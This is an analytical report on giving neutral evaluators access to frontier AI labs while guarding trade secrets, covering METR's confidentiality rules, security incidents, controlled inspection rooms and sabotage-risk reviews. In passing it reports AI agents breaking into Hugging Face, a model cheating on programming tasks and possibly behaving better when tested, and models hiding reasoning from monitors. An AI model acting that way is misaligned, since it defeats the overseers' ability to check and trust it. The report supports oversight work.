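A neutral reviewer doesn't work for a competitor of the lab, but her employer may still depend on the lab. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture does not meet this standard. Accenture and Faculty, an AI company it bought this year, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test whether the models behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the first phase, and the two companies plan to invest at least $1 billion each in this field over five years, Clubic reports. Accenture also announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude, so a harsh evaluation could hurt Accenture's sales.

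Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. Until then, labs will tend to fund evaluators they like.

METR is less exposed to this objection because it accepts no payment for its evaluations. METR's *Featured Research* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (free use of their models). METR raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, still doubts that METR is independent of Anthropic, because METR comes from the AI safety movement, with which Anthropic has close ties. His objection is mainly about leniency, but it also bears on secrecy, because people who have known each other for years have more chances to reveal a secret by accident.

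Anthropic has also begun talks with Hugging Face, which Nvidia has bought. Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading labs and develops its own models, so a Hugging Face evaluator would be much closer to being a rival's employee than a METR evaluator is.

### OpenAI's four assessors

A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that gave them less than Anthropic gave its reviewers. Apollo, a safety research organisation, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will send staff for six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

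Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, each assessor needs OpenAI's approval beforehand, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. They take no payment and work on devices that OpenAI provides. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and Transluce will publish a record of the requests and refusals. Transluce can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it expects a longer assessment with more access in early 2027.

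Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose the investigators and the staff they interview, and can set different terms for each organisation. Screening reviewers for conflicts of interest is reasonable, even if they come from a non-profit, because someone with shares in a rival lab or a job offer from one is hardly neutral. It becomes a problem if the lab can use it to reject a person who asks difficult questions. Transluce's terms at least name the grounds for screening, so Transluce would have a basis for complaint if someone were rejected for another reason.

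Using four organisations instead of one helps secrecy more than oversight. Each sees only part of OpenAI's work, so a breach at Transluce would not expose what METR knows about RL. But nobody outside OpenAI sees enough to notice if two parts do not fit together. thezvi also points out that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from a review. Its staff will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which thezvi compares to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If OpenAI or another lab ever buys an evaluator, it will also acquire what the evaluator knows about other labs. A contract with a neutral reviewer should therefore cover a change of owner, for example by letting the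 reviewed lab end the work at once and demand its material back.

### How METR keeps the labs' secrets apart

METR now works with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, so its internal rules matter more than those of any other evaluator. It outlined them in February 2026. METR assigns every piece of information one of six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, including its abilities, the dates of its tests and the name of its developer. They call the model by an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows what it stands for.

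Software enforces some of these rules. Only the researchers assigned to a model can question it or read its answers, and each evaluation has its own private copy of the analysis code. Labels on chat channels and documents show the confidentiality level, and staff cannot share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for external sharing.

METR also relies on staff habits to protect secrets. It checks the background of new staff and trains them individually, with mock questioning in which a colleague tries to get them to reveal confidential information. Its list of easy mistakes includes meeting titles on the screens outside rooms, poor soundproofing and bets on public prediction markets. Staff can also reveal something by confirming that they do *not* have access to a model, because a listener may work out by elimination which models they can access. METR keeps a log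 of slips and near-misses, reviews each one afterwards and praises people who handle secrets carefully.

METR holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which means that an auditor examined the design of its security controls at one point in time, but not how well they worked over a longer period. METR says that its confidentiality measures mainly address slips in conversation and leaks through computer systems, and that they reduce the threat from insiders by limiting who knows what. They do less about a researcher who legitimately works on Lab A's models in the spring and Lab B's in the autumn, because code names cannot stop her from carrying what she learned on the first project into the second.

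### Two near-misses

The security of a review body matters as much as the discretion of its staff. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. METR believes nobody reached sensitive data in either incident, though it calls them near-misses. The most sensitive of its four categories of company data covers architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

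In March a researcher with no sensitive access was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that also held a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had used AI to write the software, and a fault in it silently switched off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for the key. Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR's staff did not notice sooner because they were used to heavy traffic and strange error messages.

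In May METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to scan its public systems and tried to trick staff into revealing their credentials. During the same period, METR's public website for reading test transcripts had a bug that could have let visitors reach unpublished results. METR had meant the site's database to contain only data from public models, but someone had accidentally included some from restricted ones. METR took the site down after the tip and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher then found the bug and told METR. The attackers had probed the same spot, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

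METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added monitoring. It deserves credit for publishing the details, but the episode shows the risk of concentrating several labs' secrets in one organization. A thief who wants those secrets may find it easier to attack a small non-profit than any of the labs. Embedded work reduces this risk if the evaluators use only the lab's equipment, because the documents then need not reach the evaluator's servers. METR's earlier work lacked this protection because it collected model outputs on its own systems.

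### One reviewer for four labs

METR has already carried out something close to a neutral review of several rival labs. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the results. The pilot examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

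Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report about all four. No company had to show anything to the other three. If each had instead seconded one reviewer to each of the others, 12 people would have been working on rival labs' premises.

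METR made concessions to get the companies to take part. Any participant could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its information, so a fifth company could have joined and left without the public knowing. METR also avoided comparisons between companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It says that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the design and some of its judgements.

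METR's position is weaker than INPO's, because INPO can ultimately put a utility's insurance at risk. METR can criticise a lab in public, but the lab can refuse to take part next time. The pilot also relied on information that the companies chose to supply, which makes it closer to a structured interview than to an inspection of records. Still, it is good evidence that four competitors will show sensitive models to the same outsider within a month. There is no comparable evidence that they would show them to rivals' employees. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

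### Watching the evaluators and keeping them to one lab

Before Anthropic's announcement, the labs had wanted much tighter control over evaluators. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators' findings would reveal trade secrets. The safeguards under discussion included having lab staff watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator from working at two labs at once.

An escort can stop an evaluator from photographing a screen or wandering into an unrelated project. But the lab already logs what people open on its computers, which serves most of the same purpose without anyone in the room, and an escort cannot see what the evaluator remembers. Escorts also make evaluators considerably less independent. The lab learns which weaknesses the evaluators are looking for, and employees speak less freely in front of a colleague who may report the conversation. INPO's evaluators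 keep quiet about a breach for a day or two to see whether it is a habit, which would be hard to do under constant observation. METR proposed in October that labs allow private interviews with staff, which would be impossible with an escort present.

The ban on working at two labs is better justified, because an evaluator who moves between Anthropic and OpenAI every week may carry an idea across without noticing. A ban also makes a later leak easier to trace, since fewer people will have seen both labs' methods. But the ban makes sense only for individuals. If it covered whole organisations, METR could not have run its four-company pilot, and it could not study OpenAI's largest RL run while its team is at Anthropic.

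Even an individual ban uses up scarce people. Five labs with six evaluators each would need 30, and six may be far too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and compares this with large banks, which get whole teams of resident examiners. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site to investigate the agents. According to Mother Jones, the three delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

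A cooling-off period between labs would further increase the demand for evaluators. If an evaluator spends four months at one lab and must then wait six months before starting at another, she spends only 40% of her time inside labs, and the body needs two and a half times as many people to do the same work. While they wait, evaluators could work on public models or write new tests. But the labs should ask only evaluators who have seen training methods to wait. Someone who spent four months checking access rules has learned little that a competitor could use, and her experience at one lab would help her find gaps at the next.

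### When a reviewer changes jobs

The more serious leak may happen after a neutral reviewer resigns. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has inspected the auditors of US-listed companies since peer review of those firms ended, learned this from a case involving KPMG, one of the largest audit firms.

KPMG had done badly in the board's inspections. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, an official from the board, who brought confidential documents, including a list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. His new superiors asked him about the plans almost immediately. Cynthia Holder, another inspector, followed him to the firm. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board and hoped for a job at KPMG, passed her newer lists in 2016 and 2017. KPMG partners used the information to recheck audits before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended after a KPMG partner learned that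 her audit was on the list and reported the leak.

KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges that also covered cheating on staff exams. A jury convicted Wada and a senior KPMG partner of fraud, but the convictions were later thrown out because an appeals court ruled in a separate case that a regulator's confidential plans were not "property" under the fraud laws. Trade secrets are property, so an AI lab would be in a stronger legal position than the board was.

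The inspectors in this case took or sent documents, and a lab's computer logs could show this. Their motive was a job at a company that wanted their knowledge. That motive would be at least as strong in AI, where labs compete for the few people who can evaluate frontier models. A lab that hired a former evaluator could learn a competitor's methods and which checks the review body was likely to run next. If each of six evaluators had a 5% chance of joining a competing lab within a year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 26%.

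Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. For a year after leaving the regulator, senior bank examiners are forbidden by US law to work for a bank they have examined. This rule prevents a bank from rewarding a lenient examiner with a job, but it does not stop the examiner from joining one of the bank's competitors, which an AI lab has more reason to fear.

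California, where METR is based, would not enforce an evaluator's promise not to work for other labs, so the review body would have to ask the labs for promises instead. Each participating lab could agree to report when it hires a former evaluator and to keep that person off related work for six months. The agreement would not bind a company that hasn't signed it, such as a start-up or a foreign lab.

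### The dismissals at OpenAI

Secrets can also reach a neutral reviewer when the host's employees tell her more than the host intended. OpenAI says something like this happened in 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

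The researchers gave a very different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but had not specified what he had said or when, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a joint letter, the three said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*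 (2026).

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the statement. OpenAI said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, that it forgave mistakes made in good faith, and that it remained committed to admitting outside assessors. It did not say what information the researchers had shared.

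Without that detail, outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were a justified response to a leak, a reaction to criticism or both. In any case, an employee who sees three colleagues lose their jobs, at least one of them over contacts with an evaluator, will probably say less to the next evaluator, even about matters the company would be happy to share.

A lab can reduce this problem by deciding in writing, before the review begins, what each contact may discuss and whom to ask when unsure. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo sets such limits through a list of approved employees, which makes it clearer who may talk but prevents most staff from volunteering anything. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team almost as colleagues relies more on METR's duty of confidence. Anthropic's approach should produce a better review when the team has already signed strict agreements.

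### Checking the grader claim with neutral staff

If Lab A makes the grader claim and admits a neutral team on terms like those METR has at Anthropic, the excluded subjects would not cover the training configuration, the grader code or the logs. But the team would have the same access as the lab's risk assessment staff, so the lab would still have to make sure that those staff can open all of these.

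With full access, the check takes much less work. A neutral reviewer with the complete list of environments can sample each one separately, so she is much less likely to miss a fault in a rarely used environment than if she sampled at random from all the inputs. If a fault exposes the reasoning in at least half of an environment's calls, five samples from that environment will catch it about 97% of the time, since 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97. For 1,000 environments this means 5,000 inputs, which one person could read in about four weeks at two minutes each.

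Finding rarer faults takes a larger sample, so the team would also run a program that searches all the logs for reasoning. The reviewers should first test the program on copies of real inputs with passages of reasoning added, some of them reworded as summaries. If the program misses the summaries, a clean result means little, and the reviewers can spend more time on the code that assembles the graders' inputs.

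OpenAI's November agreements nearly cover this claim. METR may sample rollouts, which are records of the model's attempts, from the company's largest RL run. But the claim concerns what the grader read, and rollouts show what the model wrote, so METR would also need the grader's code or logs. Apollo will see records of how OpenAI intervened in training and might come across an accident with a grader. Neither organisation's published scope includes a systematic check of the graders.

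When the review ends, the neutral reviewer knows A's scoring instructions and the full list of its environments, which is more than visitors from rival labs would have seen. She returns to an organisation that cannot use this information, but her next assignment may be at Lab B. She might recognise a problem there that A has solved, and a helpful question ("have you tried scoring this part separately?") could give A's solution away. The review body can reduce this risk by sending different people to B, or by limiting its reviewers to questions from a checklist written by colleagues who don't know A's answers.

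A neutral body also has to find people who can read an RL pipeline. Many of them learned to do so at a frontier lab, and some may still hold shares in it. Anthropic's rule against holding shares in the company under review does not cover shares in its competitors. Someone with a stake in OpenAI has a reason to find fault with Anthropic and to remember which of its methods work. The body should ask its reviewers to sell their shares in every frontier lab before they read grader code at any of them.

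## Inspection in controlled rooms

Even reviewers who have sold their shares in the labs can leak trade secrets by accident, for example by losing a laptop. To prevent such leaks, a lab can use a controlled room, which is a physical or digital space where reviewers can examine material but not remove it. Courts and arms inspectors have relied on such rooms for decades. People often call them "clean rooms", but the term has several other meanings.

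### What people mean by "clean room"

In the simplest sense, a controlled room is a locked, guarded room where visitors read the owner's documents or code without phones or any means of copying.

Companies that plan to merge want to see each other's prices and customer lists before they commit, but antitrust law requires competitors to keep competing until the deal closes. They therefore give the data to a "clean team" of outside advisers, or of staff who have no say over prices, and the team passes on only its conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers both the isolated room and the clean team as models for audits of AI labs. Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would carry out such audits.

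In advertising, a data clean room is a software platform where a shop and a website load their customer records. The platform returns only totals, such as how many people saw an advert and then bought the product.

Programmers use the term "clean room" for a way of imitating a product without copying its code. One team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the original builds a new version from the description. Phoenix Technologies used this method in the 1980s to write start-up software compatible with IBM's personal computer.

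A safety review needs a guarded room for the files and a clean team for the people. The advertising platform belongs with tools that replace inspection by answering questions about hidden data. A lab that lends an engineer as a reviewer, then keeps that engineer away from its grader team afterward, relies on the same separation as clean-room software rewriting, although such rewriting is not a method of review.

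### A visit to a guarded room

A visit starts with a written request for specific material. Reviewers can ask only for what they know exists, so a lab that doesn't mention a set of logs will probably never have to show it. The host could also tidy the material before the reviewers arrive. A court order, *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), tried to prevent this by requiring Microsoft to show its training data as kept in the ordinary course of business.

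Next, someone checks the request against the agreed scope and removes unrelated secrets. If the host lab does this alone, it can exclude awkward evidence as out of scope. A permanent employee of the review body is a better choice, though that person will see more of the lab's secrets than anyone else on the team.

Reviewers hand over their phones, watches and bags at the door. A search can miss a small camera, and even when the rule works, it keeps reviewers from looking things up or sending a puzzling file to a colleague who would understand it.

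Inside the room, reviewers read on a machine with no internet connection and no usable ports. The machine usually belongs to the host, which can record every file they open and work out what they suspect. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the audited company cannot observe, but the host also needs a record of access to trace a leak. The review body could keep that record and open it only when someone alleges a leak. It is harder to ensure that the code on the machine is the code the lab ran.

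An officer reads the reviewers' notes before they leave the room. An officer who works for the host may strike out a criticism by calling it a secret, while one who doesn't may miss a real secret because it looks like an ordinary remark, such as "the second grader runs only on long tasks".

Finally, the team leader turns the notes into findings that leave out the secrets. This can fail through carelessness. In 2012 the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which represented Samsung in a patent dispute with Apple, failed to black out some terms of Apple's licence with Nokia in an expert's report, and Samsung's staff could read them. In 2014 a judge ordered the firm to pay the legal costs the leak caused.

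### Source-code rooms under court orders

In a patent or trade-secret suit, a company may have to show its source code to a competitor's lawyers and experts. The Northern District of California, the federal court that covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for such cases, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*, which limits use of the material to the lawsuit. Judges settle the details case by case. When a patent owner sued Apple, the court made the owner's reviewers read the code and take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied, according to eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* (2013). The court banned phones, and Apple promised a landline. The reviewers could not make electronic copies, and they had to justify any printout request that Apple objected to.

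AI companies already let outsiders inspect their training data under similar rules. In the copyright suits over ChatGPT, the plaintiffs inspect OpenAI's data in a secure room on a computer cut off from all networks, as Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported. The order for Microsoft also provides for a secure room, with a secured laptop. Neither company volunteered, but both cases show that a lab can let hostile outsiders inspect its training data without giving them a copy.

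Inspections in controlled rooms have had mixed results. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times and the Daily News reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from a machine the lawyers were using for an inspection. The lawyers did not think this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change they had requested, but they had to redo much of the work. In *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), news publishers asked the court to make OpenAI pay for the time their lawyers and experts had spent in the "Sandbox", where they reviewed its training data and the models' output. They also wanted the jury to hear that OpenAI had deleted billions of output logs. These are one side's claims, but reviewers in a secure room cannot inspect data that the host has deleted.

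Courts rely at least as much on controlling who enters. Microsoft's data are labelled "attorneys' eyes only", so the lawyers may not show them to their own clients. The *Model Confidentiality Order* (2020) of Santa Clara Superior Court, a state court in Silicon Valley, requires a party to warn the owner before showing confidential material to an expert employed by a competitor. The owner can then ask the judge to forbid it.

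Patent courts also have something close to a cooling-off period. A judge can bar lawyers who have seen an opponent's technical secrets from drafting patents in the same field, often until two years after the case ends. In *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), the appeals court for patent cases accepted that people find it very hard to suppress what they have learned, even with good intentions.

### Managed access at chemical plants

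The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, lets international inspectors into factories that make fertiliser or medicines and hold many trade secrets. Most visits check a company's routine declarations, but a member country can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site it suspects, with as little as 12 hours' notice.

The Chemical Weapons Convention balances inspection and secrecy through "managed access". Its text, given in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows the host to remove papers, cover equipment with shrouds, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. The host can also ask the inspectors to choose a number of buildings instead of seeing them all, or admit only one inspector to a sensitive area.

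In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to prove by other means that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive method they think will work, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

The same rules apply to OPCW inspectors' routine visits to many ordinary chemical plants, under Part IX of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. UKNA, the British authority that escorts the inspectors, advises companies in *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* to use managed access sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious. UKNA officials also make sure that the inspectors erase their computers' drives and take no documents away without the company's consent.

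If the inspectors cannot see enough to rule out the most dangerous chemicals, they may record an "uncertainty", which suggests to other countries that the host country has broken the treaty. In Britain, a company that refuses sufficient access can also face prosecution. This gives the company a strong reason to find another way to prove that the chemicals are absent.

Britain receives about ten inspections a year, and UKNA reports that most end without unresolved issues. But no country had ever requested a challenge inspection when UKNA wrote its guide, so the evidence on these, the most contentious visits, comes from rehearsals. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises what a British official learned from trials at government sites. The official concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, and found that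 inspectors became suspicious when their hosts seemed too helpful, because they felt they were being led.

An AI lab could copy much of this. It could hide the architecture of its models while reviewers check who can reach the weights, or let reviewers choose 50 of its 1,000 RL environments to inspect. Sampling like this is better at deterring widespread cheating than at finding a single accident. A sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including a faulty environment if there is only one, but about a 65% chance of including at least one if there are 20.

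The duty to offer other proof would be a bigger change, because OpenAI does not have to prove its claim another way if it refuses its assessors access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that, as in financial auditing, auditors draw adverse conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason.

Managed access works less well at an AI lab, though. A chemical plant may hide only what is unrelated to chemical weapons, but that includes most of its commercial secrets. A lab's scoring code is both a commercial secret and the thing the reviewers have come to inspect.

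### The Huawei centre in Banbury

In 2010 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire to examine the security of its own equipment in British networks. The inspectors worked for Huawei, so its source code did not have to leave the company, but the British government wanted them to be independent of Huawei's headquarters.

*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes the centre's safeguards. Permanent staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. Clearance typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. Staff could do the core work only inside the centre's secure premises. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, chaired the oversight board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Ernst & Young audited the centre's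 independence each year.

The board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment were under control. In its *2017 Annual Report*, the board could give "only limited assurance" because the inspectors' work had exposed new problems, although the centre had done everything the NCSC required.

The inspectors could not be sure they were reading the right code. Phone networks run binaries, the machine-readable files that a manufacturer builds from source code. The NCSC wanted the centre to show routinely that the binaries in British networks matched the ones it could build from its copy of the source code, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. During 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei supplied code that met this standard for eight product builds and promised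 to do the same for all its network products sold in Britain from that December.

The inspectors also kept finding badly written software. Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post in 2019 that the board did not blame the Chinese state for the defects. Converge Digest reported that in 2020 the board disclosed a flaw of "national significance" and doubted that Huawei could complete its planned reforms. The 39 staff wrote 30 reports that year, and the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

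The centre remained fairly independent. Ernst & Young's auditors found that the controls worked, though Huawei had delivered six of the nine pieces of hardware requested late. The board complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. The auditors did not assess the inspectors' technical skill or physical access to the building.

The centre shows that a company's own employees can criticise it for years if the government vets them and outsiders read their reports. A frontier lab could use its own staff in the same way without revealing anything to rivals. But the arrangement also depended on Huawei's wish to keep selling to British phone companies, and finding faults was easier than getting Huawei to write better software. The arrangement did not protect Huawei's market either. In July 2020 the government told operators to remove Huawei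 from their 5G networks by 2027, after new American sanctions made its future products harder to assess.

### Secure rooms for AI auditors

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, that outside auditors get full access to a model inside secure rooms like those used by intelligence agencies. Such rooms are soundproof, block radio signals and have armed guards. Their main example of a leak was a Mistral model that got out in January 2024, reportedly through an employee of another company that the French lab had shared it with. They worried that labs would respond to such leaks by giving auditors only API access, which is not enough for a thorough audit.

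They also suggested a cheaper option, a locked-down laptop with no USB port or printer connection that is used only to access the lab's own systems. The lab could lock the laptop remotely if it noticed unusual activity.

Their opinion piece leaves open how much a secure room would cost and how much it would slow auditors down. The cost is probably the smaller worry. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit based mainly on direct evidence would cost $1 million or more, so a room that cost $100,000 per audit would add at most 10%. But if working there halved an auditor's speed, reading 5,000 grader inputs would take eight weeks instead of four.

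Trials have been modest. Brundage and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used software from OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. The test ran on Nvidia chips with secure enclaves, protected areas that hide code and data even from the machine's owner. This setup can stop testers from taking the model and the lab from seeing the tests. As of January 2026, the partners had tried it only on small systems not in commercial use.

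Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators access on the labs' own devices, an arrangement that resembles the locked-down laptop more than the guarded room.

### What a room cannot keep in

A guarded room would have stopped the leak of Mistral's model weights, but it does almost nothing to protect an algorithmic insight. Even if a reviewer could smuggle out handwritten notes, copying one terabyte of weights at 40 words a minute would take her about 8,000 years. She could write a 20-word description of a new way to weight rewards in 30 seconds, and she could also memorize it.

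This is probably why the courts, the chemical inspectors and the Huawei centre all restrict who may enter. Lawyers may not show the most sensitive material to their clients. No citizen of the country that requests a challenge inspection may join the team, although that country can name an observer. The inspectors are full-time employees of the OPCW. Huawei's code stayed with people on the company's own payroll. An AI scheme that sent rivals' engineers into a controlled room would copy the physical controls of these models but not their limits on who may enter. It would have to rely on the law, which is weak against residual knowledge.

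### Checking the grader claim in a controlled room

An engineer from Lab B who inspects Lab A's training configuration, grader code and logs in a controlled room will leave with a good idea of how A scores its models, even though she takes no files. Lab A could limit this by borrowing the chemical inspectors' methods. It could replace the names of its environments with numbers, cover the scoring instructions and leave visible only the code that assembles each grader's input. A program would then search the logs and give her only the number of grader inputs in each environment that contained the model's reasoning.

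These covers protect A fairly well but weaken the check. Reasoning might reach the grader through the covered part, for instance if a template inserts a summary of the reasoning just above the scoring instructions. The engineer also can't tell whether the search program misses reworded reasoning unless she reads some of the inputs, which would show her the tasks. A would then have to give her some other proof. The obvious way is to let the review body's permanent staff look under the covers, but that again leaves the decisive part of the check to them.

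A neutral reviewer can use the same room with nothing covered. She reads the code, takes samples from every environment and leaves her notes behind. She has no product to improve, but the room still keeps A's documents off her employer's servers.

Like the Huawei inspectors, the reviewer would still need to find out whether the code in the room is the code that ran. Lab A can help by computing a fingerprint of its grader code at the start of every run, a short string that would change if anyone altered a single character. Lab A stores the fingerprint where nobody can edit it, and the reviewer computes it again in the room and compares the two. A match proves little if Lab A recorded the fingerprint of the wrong file, so she should also check the run's logs to see which file did the scoring.

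She could report her findings in two sentences saying that the code matched its fingerprint and that she found no reasoning in five inputs from each environment. An officer at the door could approve the report in a minute, but could do nothing about the scoring instructions she remembers.

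## Reviews based on summaries and indirect evidence

A lab that does not want reviewers to remember its scoring instructions can keep them hidden and supply summary evidence instead, such as reports, answers, statistics or proofs about them. Reviewers then cannot leave with the instructions, but they have to take more on trust. A reviewer who relies on a risk report that the lab wrote about itself must trust the lab for nearly everything, while one who receives a mathematical proof would, in principle, have to trust it for very little.

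### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly concern a single system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

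The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. It sets AAL-2, which involves more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, as the near-term goal for the leading labs. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible today for technical and organisational reasons, and asks the leading labs to start pilots.

The table lists the forms of summary evidence by how much the reviewer must trust the lab, from most to least. The last column is a judgement based on the paper's outline of the levels. The levels describe whole audits, so each form of evidence can only contribute to a level.

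| Form | What the lab puts in | What the reviewer gets | Level it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written risk report | Its own argument and the evidence it chose | A document to criticise | AAL-1 |
| Signed assurances | A yes or no to the reviewer's statements | A claim that someone may later disprove | AAL-1 |
| Answers and interviews | Written replies and staff time | Details, and a chance to notice contradictions | AAL-1, or AAL-2 if the reviewer picks the staff |
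| Statistics | Counts from its own records | Numbers without the records | AAL-1, or AAL-2 if the reviewer can repeat the count |
| AI reader | Hidden records | Answers to the reviewer's own questions | AAL-2 |
| Proofs about training | Data, code and weights, fixed in advance | Evidence that a stated computation took place | AAL-3 or AAL-4, once the methods work at scale |

### Risk reports that the lab writes

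In a risk report, a lab argues that its model is safe enough, and outside reviewers look for flaws in the argument. The lab chooses which dangers to discuss. It could dishonestly leave out an experiment that went badly, or carelessly put too much weight on a weak test.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe through their own harmful actions. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy. Anthropic revised its report during the review, which took about ten weeks, and the number of significant problems METR listed fell from six to three.

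METR agreed that the risk was low, but it doubted one of Anthropic's main arguments, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might pursue bad goals without ever writing about them, and that doing so need not be a complex task.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR saw five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR thought the model might recognise when Anthropic was testing it and behave better. It had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks, and suspected other misbehaviour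 that nobody had found.

When the first review came out, METR said that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its own review practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic reasoned sensibly from the facts it presented, but weak evidence that Anthropic presented all the relevant facts.

### Assurances and interviews

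For the 2025 review, METR also wrote a checklist of statements that it needed to be true and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests. Another, close to the grader claim, was that training had not directly penalised the model for writing about scheming or cheating in its reasoning.

A dishonest lab would find it harder to give an assurance like this than a vague report, because a former employee could expose a false "yes" as a lie. METR tried to make exposure more likely by asking Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. But an honest lab can also give a false assurance if the person who fills in the form is mistaken.

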